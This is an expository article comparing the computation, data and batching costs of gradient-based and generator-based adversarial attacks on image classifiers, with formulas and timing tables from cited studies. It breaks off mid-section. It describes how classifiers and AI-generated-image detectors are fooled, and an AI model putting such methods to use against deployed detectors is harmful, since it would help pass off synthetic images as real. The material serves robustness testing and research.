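# Computational cost and data requirements of learned and non-learned adversarial attacks

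## What separates learned from non-learned attacks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered so that a trained model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise what it shows. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for deep neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then showed that changing each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record could make GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, give it a different label.

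An adversarial attack is a procedure for producing inputs intended to make a model err. Non-learned attacks need only a model and a simple update rule, while learned attacks also need an additional deep network, which someone must train and which takes time to run. Researchers use both mostly to find out how robust a model is, but the two kinds need computation for different things.

### Models, bounds and goals

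The target model is the model whose robustness is being tested. A white-box attack computes gradients through the target, which requires access to its architecture and parameters. An attacker without that access can query the target repeatedly and use its outputs, or can use a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker can fully inspect. A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on the surrogate and then tries it on the target. Transfer works because classifiers with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered image.

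An attack's success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which it achieves its aim, but papers differ in which inputs they count. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only examples that already fool the surrogate, which usually gives a higher rate than counting every image.

Most attacks limit the change to any pixel to a maximum called the perturbation bound, ε (epsilon). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 allows each colour value to move by at most 8 in either direction. Papers write this bound as 8, 8/255 or roughly 0.03. The test is meaningful only if the bound is small, because an attacker who can change values by more than half the range can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Some attacks drop the bound and try to keep the image natural-looking by other means, for instance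 by recolouring a wall.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one label chosen beforehand, which is generally harder.

### Attacks that need only gradients

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss:

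x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The method keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. It needs one image, its label, one forward pass through the model and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

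Goodfellow and colleagues derived the rule from a linear model. If such a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step shifts its output by εmn, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the one-step attack caused an error rate of 87.15% at a bound of 0.1. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were significantly less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones, which is evidence against the linear assumption behind the rule. When a network is not linear along that direction, a method that follows one straight line can easily miss better points nearby.

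Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. The search usually starts from a random point within the bound, and a tester can repeat it from several such points. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired label and takes steps that lower the loss. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, and the other requirements are the same as for the one-step method.

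Extra steps make an attack stronger, but with diminishing returns. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand attacks and measured its accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% after twenty. On a similarly hardened classifier of handwritten digits, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts took fifty times as many gradient computations but lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 89.3%.

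Mądry and colleagues found that gradient searches from up to 100,000 random starts per image kept ending at similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better points, though isolated ones might exist. Learned attacks also depend on gradients, because their generators are trained with gradients through a classifier. If the conjecture holds, a learned attack on a white-box target has little room to be stronger than a non-learned attack under the same bound. It could still be faster, transfer better, or alter images in a different way.

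### Attacks that train a generator

A generator is a network that turns an input into an adversarial one in a single forward pass. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, took the idea from artistic style transfer, where a trained network had already replaced a slow gradient search on each picture. In simplified notation, their training objective is to choose the generator's weights φ so as to minimise

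Σᵢ [β · D(g(xᵢ), xᵢ) + F(f(g(xᵢ)))]

over a set of training images xᵢ. The generator is g, and f is the model under attack, either the target or a surrogate. D measures how far the altered image is from the original, F is small when f gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and β sets the balance. The parameters of f stay frozen, but gradients pass back through it to reach the generator.

Baluja and Fischer's version doesn't need labeled training images. They ran each image through f, moved the chosen wrong label to the top of the resulting ranking, and trained the generator to produce images that make f give this altered output. They needed a separate generator for each chosen label, so ten for the ten digits. Lowering β tenfold raised one design's average success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% but damaged the digits more visibly.

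Later generators were trained with different objectives. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the closeness term and rescaled the generator's output so that it always met the bound. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, kept a penalty on size and added a discriminator, another network that learns to tell altered images from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. On handwritten digits, the full objective reached a success rate of 98.3%, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried a discriminator, on a somewhat different task, and got worse results, so it is unclear whether the extra training is generally worthwhile.

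Once training ends, the attacker can discard f. Attacking a new image then takes one forward pass through g and no gradient computation. Baluja and Fischer expected this to be faster than even the one-step gradient attack, as long as g is not much larger than f. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists fast execution as the advantage of generator attacks, and the extra network and its complex training as the disadvantage.

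### Attacks that borrow a network

Other learned attacks train nothing new. They take a network that already exists for another task and use it in a search that starts afresh for every image. A common form is to minimise

L(θ, C(x, z), t)

over z, where C is the borrowed network, z stands for whatever inputs control it, and t is the wrong label wanted. In the colour attack of Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, C is a colourisation network and z the colour hints given to it. The borrowed network has learned what plausible colours look like, and this knowledge does the work of a perturbation bound. The price is that each step of the search runs forward and backward through two networks.

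Attacks can also use a borrowed network in other ways. In a companion attack, Bhattad and colleagues adjusted the image directly and used the pretrained classifier VGG19 to measure how closely its texture matched that of another picture. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) used a segmentation network to find people, sky, water and vegetation, then tried random colour changes that left those regions unchanged or limited how much their colours could shift. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, play a similar role in more recent attacks.

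These attacks are learned because they use a borrowed network, not because they recolour images. In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used gradients to optimise the parameters of a simple colour filter. Their attack also changes colours, but it is non-learned because it needs no additional network.

### Where the line runs

In every attack described here, the target is a deep network, and so is any surrogate. A learned attack uses another trained network in addition to these, while a non-learned attack needs no such network and no training data of its own. An attacker who has no surrogate must obtain one for either kind of attack, which can take considerable work. Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate a closed digit classifier, and their generator fooled the classifier on 30.7% of images. The rate was 93.4% when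 they kept querying the classifier and updated the surrogate and generator together.

Gu and colleagues make a similar distinction between optimisation-based attacks, which search at the time of attack without an added generative model, and generation-based attacks, which use a generative model dedicated to the purpose. Borrowed networks fit neither description well because they are additional but not dedicated. The two divisions also sometimes differ. Gu and colleagues class a method that trains a small image-transforming network alongside the perturbation as optimisation-based, although it is learned by the definition used here.

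Universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that each fool a model when added to most images, fall between learned and non-learned attacks. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed such patterns without an additional network. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that would push that image over the model's decision boundary, adds the change to the pattern, and projects the result back within the size bound. It makes several passes through the set, until the pattern fools a large enough share of the images.

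This search is non-learned, but like training, it needs data and computation in advance. With 10,000 images and a bound of 10/255, the pattern for GoogLeNet changed the label of 78.9% of images outside the set. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed the label of more than 30%. Attacking a new image then takes a single addition, which is less computation than any generator needs. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes versions that use no images and instead search for a pattern that strongly activates the model's hidden layers, though Poursaeed and colleagues judged the results of one of them weaker.

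A generator can also produce universal patterns, and comparing these with its image-specific changes shows how much tailoring the change to each image improves the attack. At the same bound of 10/255, Poursaeed and colleagues fooled the classifier Inception-v3 on 98.3% of images with image-specific changes and on 82.7% with a single pattern. On VGG-16, an older classifier, the rates were 80.8% with image-specific changes and 83.7% with a single pattern, so running a network on every image gave no benefit there.

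### Four costs, and why a tester cares

The comparison turns on four costs:

- Training data are the images needed before the attack can handle its first input. For a borrowed network, they include the images that went into its original training, even if the attacker never sees them.
- Training time is the computation spent beforehand. If a trained attack is faster per image than an untrained one, there is a break-even point, the number of images after which its total time is lower.
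- Time per image, or latency, is how long one image takes from start to finish.
- The gain from batching is the rise in throughput, the number of images finished per second, when a graphics processor handles many together. A fast attack on single images need not keep its lead in large batches.

The first two can be zero for a non-learned attack. The others depend on the number of passes and the size of the networks, which one can mostly work out from the algorithm.

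The computation and data that an attack needs determine how thorough a robustness test can be. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. It can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because a failed attack does not show that no adversarial example exists. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier would have seemed ten percentage points more robust to a tester who stopped after one gradient step. Testers can use the time saved on each image for more steps, more starting points or a second kind of attack. But a generator fits the model it was trained against, so a tester comparing twenty versions of a classifier may have to train twenty generators, whereas a gradient attack can run on each version without any training. Published rankings are of limited help in choosing an attack. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*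 (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) assembled 576 gradient-based attacks from interchangeable parts and compared them on seven datasets. Which attack did best depended heavily on the dataset, on whether the model had been hardened, and on how the study weighed computation against the size of the change to the input.

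## Counting the cost from the algorithms

A tester can estimate much of the computation an attack needs before running it by counting how many times each network has to run. The count shows how the computation grows with the number of steps, images and models, and gives a rough ratio between the computation two attacks need. It does not give a time in seconds, which also depends on the hardware and on how well the code uses it.

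### Passes per image

One forward pass through the model under attack is a convenient unit for measuring an attack's computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that a backward pass in training a deep network usually takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Half of those operations compute gradients for the network's parameters, and the other half carry the gradient back from each layer to the one before. An attack needs only the second half, because the parameters stay fixed. Its backward pass therefore takes about as many operations as a forward pass, and a full gradient step is equivalent to about two forward passes.

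This agrees with *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025), which estimates that a robustness test with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of how software computes gradients, reports that computing a gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function itself. The figure of three fits an attack whose code also computes the parameter gradients and then discards them.

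In the table, M is the compute needed for a forward pass through the model under attack, G through a generator, B through a borrowed network and U through the denoising network of a diffusion model. T is the number of attack steps, R the number of starting points and S the number of denoising steps.

| Attack | Passes for one image | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 forward and 1 backward through the model | 2M |
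| T gradient steps from R starts | RT forward and RT backward through the model | 2RTM |
| Trained generator | 1 forward through the generator | G |
| T-step search through a borrowed network | T forward and T backward through both networks | 2T(M + B) |
| T-step search through S denoising steps | S forward to prepare, then T forward and T backward through the whole chain and the model | SU + 2T(SU + M) |

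A generator needs less computation per image than the one-step attack if G is below 2M. Even a generator that takes ten times as much computation to run as the model needs less per image than an attack with six gradient steps. The strongest test that Mądry and colleagues ran on their digit classifier, with 100 steps from each of 20 starts, takes about 4,000M per image.

If a borrowed network takes nine times as much compute as the classifier, each step of a search through both takes ten times as much as a plain gradient step. But a learned attack doesn't have to run its extra network at every step. ColorFool runs its segmentation network once (B) and then runs one forward pass through the classifier (M) for each colour change it tries, so K tries take B + KM.

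Diffusion models make the chain much longer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, first ran the denoising process backwards to find a noisy latent, a compressed code from which the model can rebuild the original image. They then searched for a change to that latent which makes the rebuilt image fool a surrogate:

minimise −J(x′, y) over x_S, where x′ = Denoise(Denoise(… Denoise(x_S)))

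Here x_S is the latent, J is the surrogate's loss on the true label y, and Denoise is applied S times. Each trial change to the latent has to go through all S steps before the surrogate can classify the result, and the gradient has to pass back through the same steps.

In its published settings, *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) alters the latent at step 20 of a 50-step schedule and makes 20 attack iterations. It keeps two coupled copies of the latent, so each denoising step calls the denoising network twice. One image therefore takes 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 forward and 800 backward passes through that network, plus 40 forward passes to prepare the latent. IDATA also recomputes intermediate results to save memory, which adds further forward passes. A plain 20-step gradient attack takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes through a classifier.

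An attack can use a denoising chain without backpropagating gradients through it. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adjusts the latent between denoising steps using only the target's outputs. Each adjustment may use up to Q queries, so the maximum is (S + 1)Q queries per image, where S is the number of denoising steps. With ten steps, this is eleven times the maximum for a single query search. The actual number can be much lower, because each adjustment stops as soon as the decoded image fools the target.

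A gradient attack with a fixed number of steps does not need a full pass at every step. Hou and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 classifier and found that after a few steps its internal activations barely changed from one step to the next, so most of the computation repeated earlier work. Testers with limited computation usually drop the last steps. Hou and colleagues instead kept all the steps but recomputed a layer's activations only where they had changed enough, and reused the old values elsewhere. When they used this method to train classifiers against attacks, it gave comparable results with 30% of the original computation. The method cannot save computation for a generator, which runs only once per image.

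### Training time and the break-even point

Training a generator also has a countable cost. For each training image, the generator and the model both run forward. The gradient then goes back through the frozen model, at a cost of about M, and through the generator, at a cost of about 2G because the generator's parameters do need gradients. With n training images and E epochs, or runs through the whole training set, the total is about

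nE(3G + 2M)

The time to attack N images is the training time plus N times the time per image:

total time = T_train + N · t

T_train is zero for a non-learned attack. The two totals are equal when T_train + N · t_generator = N · t_iterative, which gives the break-even point

N = T_train / (t_iterative − t_generator)

A fractional result should be rounded up. The formula applies only if the generator is faster per image, since otherwise it never makes up the time spent on training. It also assumes both attacks are strong enough for the tester's purpose.

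Once the generator is much faster than the iterative attack, speeding it up further has little effect on the break-even point. Cutting t_generator from a hundredth of t_iterative to a thousandth lowers the break-even point by less than 1%, whereas halving the training time halves it. Halving the number of gradient steps in the iterative attack roughly doubles the break-even point.

Putting the pass counts into the formula gives a lower limit on the break-even point without any timing measurements. If time is proportional to the number of operations, the break-even point against a T-step attack is always above nE/T. A generator that trains on 4,000 images for 30 epochs needs 120,000 gradients through the model, as many as a ten-step attack uses on 12,000 images or a 100-step attack on 1,200. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues,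 2026) reports measured break-even points from about 600 to 8,000 images against two iterative attacks, for generators trained on 4,000 images each.

If every combination of k target labels and m models needs its own generator, the break-even point for the whole test becomes

N_total = k · m · T_train / (t_iterative − t_generator)

The number of attack networks to train can also grow with the number of detectors and image generators tested. Awad and colleagues tested four detectors of AI-generated images on pictures from five generators, and trained a separate attack network for each of the 20 combinations.

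### A worked example with invented numbers

The following figures are invented to give round results. Training a generator takes two hours, or 7,200 seconds. The trained generator then needs 0.1 seconds per image, while a gradient attack needs 1 second. Both handle one image at a time. The break-even point is 7,200 / (1 − 0.1) = 8,000 images.

On a test set of 10,000 images, the gradient attack takes 10,000 seconds and the generator takes 7,200 + 1,000 = 8,200 seconds, so the generator saves half an hour. Suppose the tester has five versions of the model.

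| Test | Images attacked | Gradient attack | Generator, with training | Break-even point, all versions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10,000 | 10,000 s | 8,200 s | 8,000 |
| Five versions, a new generator for each, 10,000 images each | 50,000 | 50,000 s | 41,000 s | 40,000 |
| Five versions, a new generator for each, 2,000 images each | 10,000 | 10,000 s | 37,000 s | 40,000 |
| Five versions, one generator for all, 10,000 images each | 50,000 | 50,000 s | 12,200 s | 8,000 |

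Retraining the generator for each version raises the total break-even point from 8,000 to 40,000 images. If the tester runs the full set of 10,000 images on every version, the learned attack still takes less time than the gradient attack, because each generator attacks more than the 8,000 images it needs to break even. If the tester divides the 10,000 images among the versions, each generator attacks only 2,000, and the learned attack takes almost four times as long as the gradient attack.

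Reusing one generator gives by far the lowest total, but it makes four of the five tests transfer attacks. A later version might resist the old generator only because its parameters have changed, which the tester could mistake for greater robustness.

Failed and exploratory runs also count toward training time. A tester who trains three generators to choose the weight β in Baluja and Fischer's objective, and keeps one, has spent 21,600 seconds on training. This raises the break-even point for a single model to 24,000 images, more than the test set contains.

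### Whether a borrowed network's training counts

Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator that others had pretrained on a massive collection of images paired with text. It is debatable whether T_train should include Stable Diffusion's pretraining.

The argument for leaving out the training of a pretrained image generator is that it has already been done. Anyone can download the network, and another attack requires no further training of it. Non-learned transfer attacks also usually rely on a pretrained network, a surrogate classifier that someone else trained on a large set of labelled photographs, and comparisons do not normally add that training to the computation counted for projected gradient descent. Counting the generator's training but not the classifier's would be inconsistent.

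Whether an attack can rely on a public network depends on the field. A tester working with an unusual kind of medical scan or industrial sensor may find no suitable one, and would then have to collect images and train a network before attacking. A white-box gradient attack doesn't have this problem because it uses the model under test.

The pretraining data may also contribute directly to an attack's success. Chen and colleagues argue that a diffusion model trained on large-scale data can recognise objects, so it can serve as an implicit surrogate. Part of their attack spreads the diffusion model's attention evenly over the image, away from the labelled object, to improve transfer. If their explanation is right, comparing their attack with one that uses a single classifier partly means comparing different amounts of training data.

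Time and data are best counted separately. A tester of ordinary photograph classifiers can use a public network, so they spend no time on training and only have to run the network at every step. The method still requires data, because the attack could not work without a network that had learned from such images. Where no such network exists, the tester has to supply the data and train one, and the training may take longer than all the attacks that follow.

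### How batching changes the time per image

The worked example ran images one at a time, which wastes much of a graphics processor's capacity. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, an A100 contains 108 processing units, and a function that supplies only one block of work occupies only one of them. Efficient use typically takes several times as many blocks as units, because some units are idle while the last blocks finish. For example, on a processor with eight units, 12 equal blocks run in two rounds, and half the units are idle in the second. A small network processing one image may not provide enough blocks.

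Memory traffic is another reason. The processor has to fetch a layer's parameters whether it uses them for one image or for hundreds. In an example from NVIDIA, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs one arithmetic operation per byte moved when the batch contains a single input, and 315 when it contains 512. The V100, an older NVIDIA processor, can perform 40 to 139 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, depending on where the data are stored. With a single input, it therefore spends most of its time waiting for data.

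A rough model of the time for a batch of b images is

time(b) ≈ max(t₀, b · t₁)

where t₀ is the shortest time in which the network can run at all, and t₁ is the time each image adds once the processor is full. Below b = t₀/t₁, extra images are nearly free and throughput rises in proportion to b. Above it, throughput stays at 1/t₁ and each batch simply takes longer.

Measured throughput follows this pattern but levels off more gradually. *Latency and Throughput Characterization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Mobile Computer Vision* (2018) reports that increasing the batch size from 50 to 100 images on a Titan V processor hardly increased an image classifier's throughput but almost doubled its latency. *A-GHOST* (2026), which describes a system for streaming data to graphics processors, reports the same levelling-off and attributes part of the gain before it to spreading the fixed overhead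 of launching each operation over more inputs.

The gain from batching also depends on the network. Zhao and Georgantas (2025), in *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency*, found that larger batches, up to eight inputs, raised throughput by more than 200% for the classifier ResNet-50 but by only 26.5% for RoBERTa-B, a heavier language model. A heavy network can fill the processor with few inputs, so attacks that run a large diffusion model probably gain less from batching than attacks on a small classifier.

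Each step of a gradient attack depends on the result of the previous one, so batching does not reduce the latency for a single image. It can only process different images, or different random starts for the same image, in parallel. A generator therefore keeps its advantage when a user is waiting for one result, but may lose part of it when a tester has thousands of images ready.

#### Memory limits

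To compute a gradient, software generally has to keep results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. In the worst case, this storage grows in proportion to the number of operations, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*. A generator that only runs forward can discard each result once later layers no longer need it. Every image in a batch needs its own storage, so the largest batch is roughly the memory left after loading the networks, divided by the memory per image.

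Attacks that search through a second network need more memory per image, so they have to use smaller batches. Denoising chains need the most memory because the stored results accumulate over the steps, unless the attack recomputes them, as the method of Pan and colleagues does. The attacks with the most passes per image may therefore benefit least from batching.

#### Stopping early

An untargeted white-box attack can stop as soon as the model gives a wrong label. Checking for this adds almost no computation, because each step's forward pass already produces the label. When images run one at a time, the total time depends on the average number of steps. In the worked example, if stopping early halves the gradient attack's average time to 0.5 seconds per image, the break-even point rises from 8,000 to 18,000 images.

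The saving from stopping early is harder to obtain in a batch. In another invented case, 63 of 64 images succeed after five steps and the last takes 100. Running the images separately takes 415 gradient computations, while running the whole batch until the last image succeeds takes 6,400. The program can remove finished images, but it then spends 95 steps on a batch of one and leaves most of the processor idle. Refilling the batch with new images avoids this but makes the code more complicated. A transfer attack that cannot query its target has no comparable signal for when to stop, so it normally runs for a fixed number of steps.

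#### The effect on the break-even point

Training normally uses batches already, so batching the attacks reduces the time per image but leaves T_train unchanged. If batching makes both attacks in the worked example five times as fast, the gradient attack takes 0.2 seconds per image and the generator 0.02. The generator is still ten times as fast, but the break-even point rises from 8,000 images to 40,000 (7,200 / 0.18). A break-even point measured on single images can therefore be far too low for a tester who works in batches.

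### Speed and memory of nine gradient attacks

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured nine non-learned attacks designed for transfer, including their own, gradient-guided sampling (GGS). Before each update, GGS computes 20 gradients at points near the current image, using the previous gradient to help choose each point. The table gives results on three surrogates, in the order ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-B.

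| Attack | Batch size | Images per second | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 64 / 64 / 32 | 43.5 / 52.6 / 27.0 | 8.37 / 5.96 / 5.47 |
| NI-FGSM | 64 / 64 / 32 | 47.6 / 41.7 / 26.3 | 8.36 / 5.96 / 5.47 |
| GI-FGSM | 64 / 64 / 32 | 31.3 / 27.8 / 18.2 | 8.38 / 6.02 / 5.47 |
| GGS | 64 / 64 / 32 | 4.9 / 6.6 / 1.9 | 8.78 / 6.24 / 5.53 |
| VMI-FGSM | 64 / 64 / 32 | 4.7 / 6.4 / 1.8 | 8.60 / 6.14 / 5.56 |
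| GRA | 64 / 64 / 32 | 4.7 / 6.4 / 1.8 | 8.76 / 6.35 / 5.55 |
| PGN | 64 / 64 / 32 | 2.5 / 3.6 / 1.0 | 8.93 / 6.26 / 5.55 |
| ANDA | 1 / 1 / 1 | 3.6 / 2.4 / 1.4 | 3.23 / 2.42 / 4.57 |
| RAP | 16 / 16 / 16 | 0.25 / 0.15 / 0.13 | 21.3 / 20.5 / 21.5 |

The number of passes explains much of the difference in speed. GGS, VMI-FGSM and GRA all make ten updates with 20 samples each, and their speeds are almost equal. PGN uses the same settings but runs at about half the speed, as expected if calculating how the gradient changes takes a second gradient per sample. Doubling the samples in GGS from 20 to 40 cut its speed on ResNet-50 from 4.9 to 2.5 images per second. RAP makes 400 updates with up to eight inner steps each, so it computes up to 3,600 gradients, compared with 200 for GGS. It was about 20 times as slow as GGS on ResNet-50.

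The counts are a less accurate guide to speed for the fastest attacks. MI-FGSM has no inner loop, so with ten updates it should be about 20 times as fast as GGS. It was nine times as fast on ResNet-50 and 14 times as fast on ViT-B, possibly because fixed steps such as loading images take up a larger share of a short run.

Two of the rows are hard to compare with the rest because their batch sizes differ. ANDA's algorithm limited it to one image at a time, which explains its low memory use, but the table does not show how much this also slowed it down. RAP ran with a batch size of 16 because of memory limits. On ResNet-50, it used more than twice as much memory as GGS with a quarter as many images per batch.

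Neither the number of passes nor the speed predicts how strong an attack is. Niu and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a bound of 16/255 and tested them on nine models, including ResNet-50. VMI-FGSM and GRA required practically the same amount of computation, but their average success rates were 53.8% and 73.4%. GGS reached 82.1% with about that much computation, while RAP reached 52.1% with many times as much.

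## Timings of trained generators, and how many images repay the training

Most published timings of generator attacks exclude training time, so they do not give a break-even point, but several studies describe their settings in enough detail to calculate a minimum for it.

### Timings that leave out training

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, trained a network to generate images from random numbers and a label, without starting from an existing image. They then trained it further so that its images fooled a chosen classifier while staying close to its earlier output. On a Titan X graphics processor, it produced 1,000 handwritten digits in 0.2 seconds. For the same number of images, the one-step gradient attack took 0.3 seconds and 20 steps of projected gradient descent took 1.8 seconds. Wang and colleagues do not report the batch size or the training time.

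A generator saves little time on such a small classifier. It is 1.6 milliseconds per image faster than projected gradient descent, or 16 seconds faster on 10,000 digits. Even if training took only ten minutes, it would take 375,000 images to recover that time. Fixed overheads probably distort the comparison too, since 20 steps took only six times as long as one.

AT-GAN also serves a different purpose from a gradient attack. Against a classifier hardened with projected gradient descent, it reached a success rate of 91.4%, compared with 5.9% for projected gradient descent itself, but its digits did not have to stay within a bound around a real image. AT-GAN cannot attack a particular image, so a tester cannot use it to measure robust accuracy on an existing test set.

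*CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger speed-up. Its Content-aware Adversarial Attack Generator took 1.44 seconds to attack 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a V100 GPU, targeting a random wrong label for each. Projected gradient descent, with at most 50 steps, took 12 minutes and 56 seconds, about 540 times as long. It succeeded slightly more often (99.6% against 97.3%), with changes of about the same overall size. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, took over ten hours for only 1,000 images, though its changes were less than a tenth as large.

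Phan and colleagues do not state the batch size. They ran the gradient attacks with the Foolbox library. If Foolbox processed images one at a time while the generator processed them in large batches, part of the 540-fold difference comes from batching.

The paper does not report how long it took to train the generator for 500 epochs, but a minimum can be calculated from the generator's speed. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 500 epochs require 25 million forward passes through the generator, which take an hour at the measured 0.144 milliseconds per image. Projected gradient descent took about 78 milliseconds per image, so the generator must attack at least 46,000 images to repay its training time, over four times as many as were attacked in the paper. The true number must be considerably higher, because this minimum leaves out every backward pass and all of the classifier's computation.

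The generator receives the target label as an input, so one network serves every label and training time does not multiply with the number of labels. For the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, the network and its label data take up 222 megabytes, while separate generators would take up about 30 gigabytes.

#### One image at a time

*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports speed and memory measurements on a GTX 1080 with a batch size of one. Its generator, SSAE, uses no discriminator and learns which parts of an image to change most. Lu, Hu and colleagues compared it with Xiao and colleagues' generator, AdvGAN, and with two gradient attacks. The images came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Before the attacks, ResNet-18 classified 94.0% of them correctly and DenseNet-121 86.3%.

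| Attack | Images per second, ResNet-18 / DenseNet-121 | Accuracy after the attack (%) | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 60.9 / 16.0 | 94.0 / 10.8 | 741 / 1,251 |
| SSAE | 27.1 / 11.7 | 11.1 / 19.2 | 773 / 1,283 |
| One gradient step | 11.5 / 1.6 | 8.9 / 22.5 | 1,579 / 6,559 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.43 / 0.08 | 78.4 / 70.4 | 1,437 / 6,461 |

The fastest attack on ResNet-18, AdvGAN, did not lower the model's accuracy. Projected gradient descent was the slowest and lowered accuracy only a little, far less than the one-step gradient attack. Its images were much closer to the originals than those of the other working attacks, so with these settings it probably used only a small part of the permitted change. SSAE's roughly 60-fold speed-up over projected gradient descent on ResNet-18 is therefore a poor measure of its speed advantage. The one-step attack is a better comparison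 because it was about as strong as SSAE. SSAE was 2.4 times as fast as the one-step attack on ResNet-18 and 7.5 times as fast on DenseNet-121.

SSAE has a clearer advantage in memory use. On DenseNet-121, the gradient attacks, which have to store intermediate results, used about five times as much memory as SSAE.

SSAE was less than half as fast on DenseNet-121 as on ResNet-18. A trained generator does not need the classifier to alter an image, so the timed runs probably included classifying the altered images. They did not include the 40 epochs of training.

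#### Over two thousand images per second

In *GE-AdvGAN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report the highest speed on ImageNet photographs among these studies, 2,217.7 images per second on an RTX 2080 Ti, compared with 1.3 to 13.4 for five iterative attacks. They left out training time because the generator needs training only once, and they did not state the batch size. The iterative attacks may have been slow partly because they ran in small batches. One of them, MIM (another name for MI-FGSM), ran at 7.4 images per second, while Niu and colleagues measured 27 to 53 for the same method in batches of 32 or 64, though not necessarily on comparable hardware.

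Zhu and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs, which at the measured speeds takes 135 seconds with MIM and 13 minutes with NAA, the slowest attack. The generator saved time over either attack on this set only if its training took less time than that attack. But each training update averages gradients from ten altered copies of the image, so 60 epochs require 600 gradients through the surrogate for every training image, as many as a ten-step attack uses on 60 images.

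The additional gradients were meant to improve transfer. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the generator fooled three hardened classifiers on 70% to 82% of images, compared with 32% to 50% for NAA. A tester might accept the training time for these higher success rates, even without any saving per image.

*Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to 12 other ways of computing the training gradients and reports exactly the same speed, 2,217.7 images per second. This is plausible because the choice of training gradients does not affect how fast the finished network runs, but a figure identical to the last decimal is probably the original measurement repeated. The paper also lists time-consuming training as a disadvantage of GE-AdvGAN.

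### Tricker, with the training included

Awad and colleagues did count the training when they tested detectors of AI-generated images. Their attack network, Tricker, has about 8 million parameters and redraws a synthetic image so that a detector classifies it as real. One part of the training loss falls as the detector's confidence that the image is real increases, and another penalises the average difference from the original.

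Of the four detectors, GramNet is a light model that examines texture with a ResNet-18. RINE and D³ use CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder, and SPAI analyses an image's frequencies with a smaller transformer. The synthetic images came from BigGAN, VQDM, VAR, and versions 1.5 and 3.5 of Stable Diffusion. Each of these five sources supplied 4,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Training could last up to 60 epochs but ended early if the validation loss did not improve for four epochs in a row.

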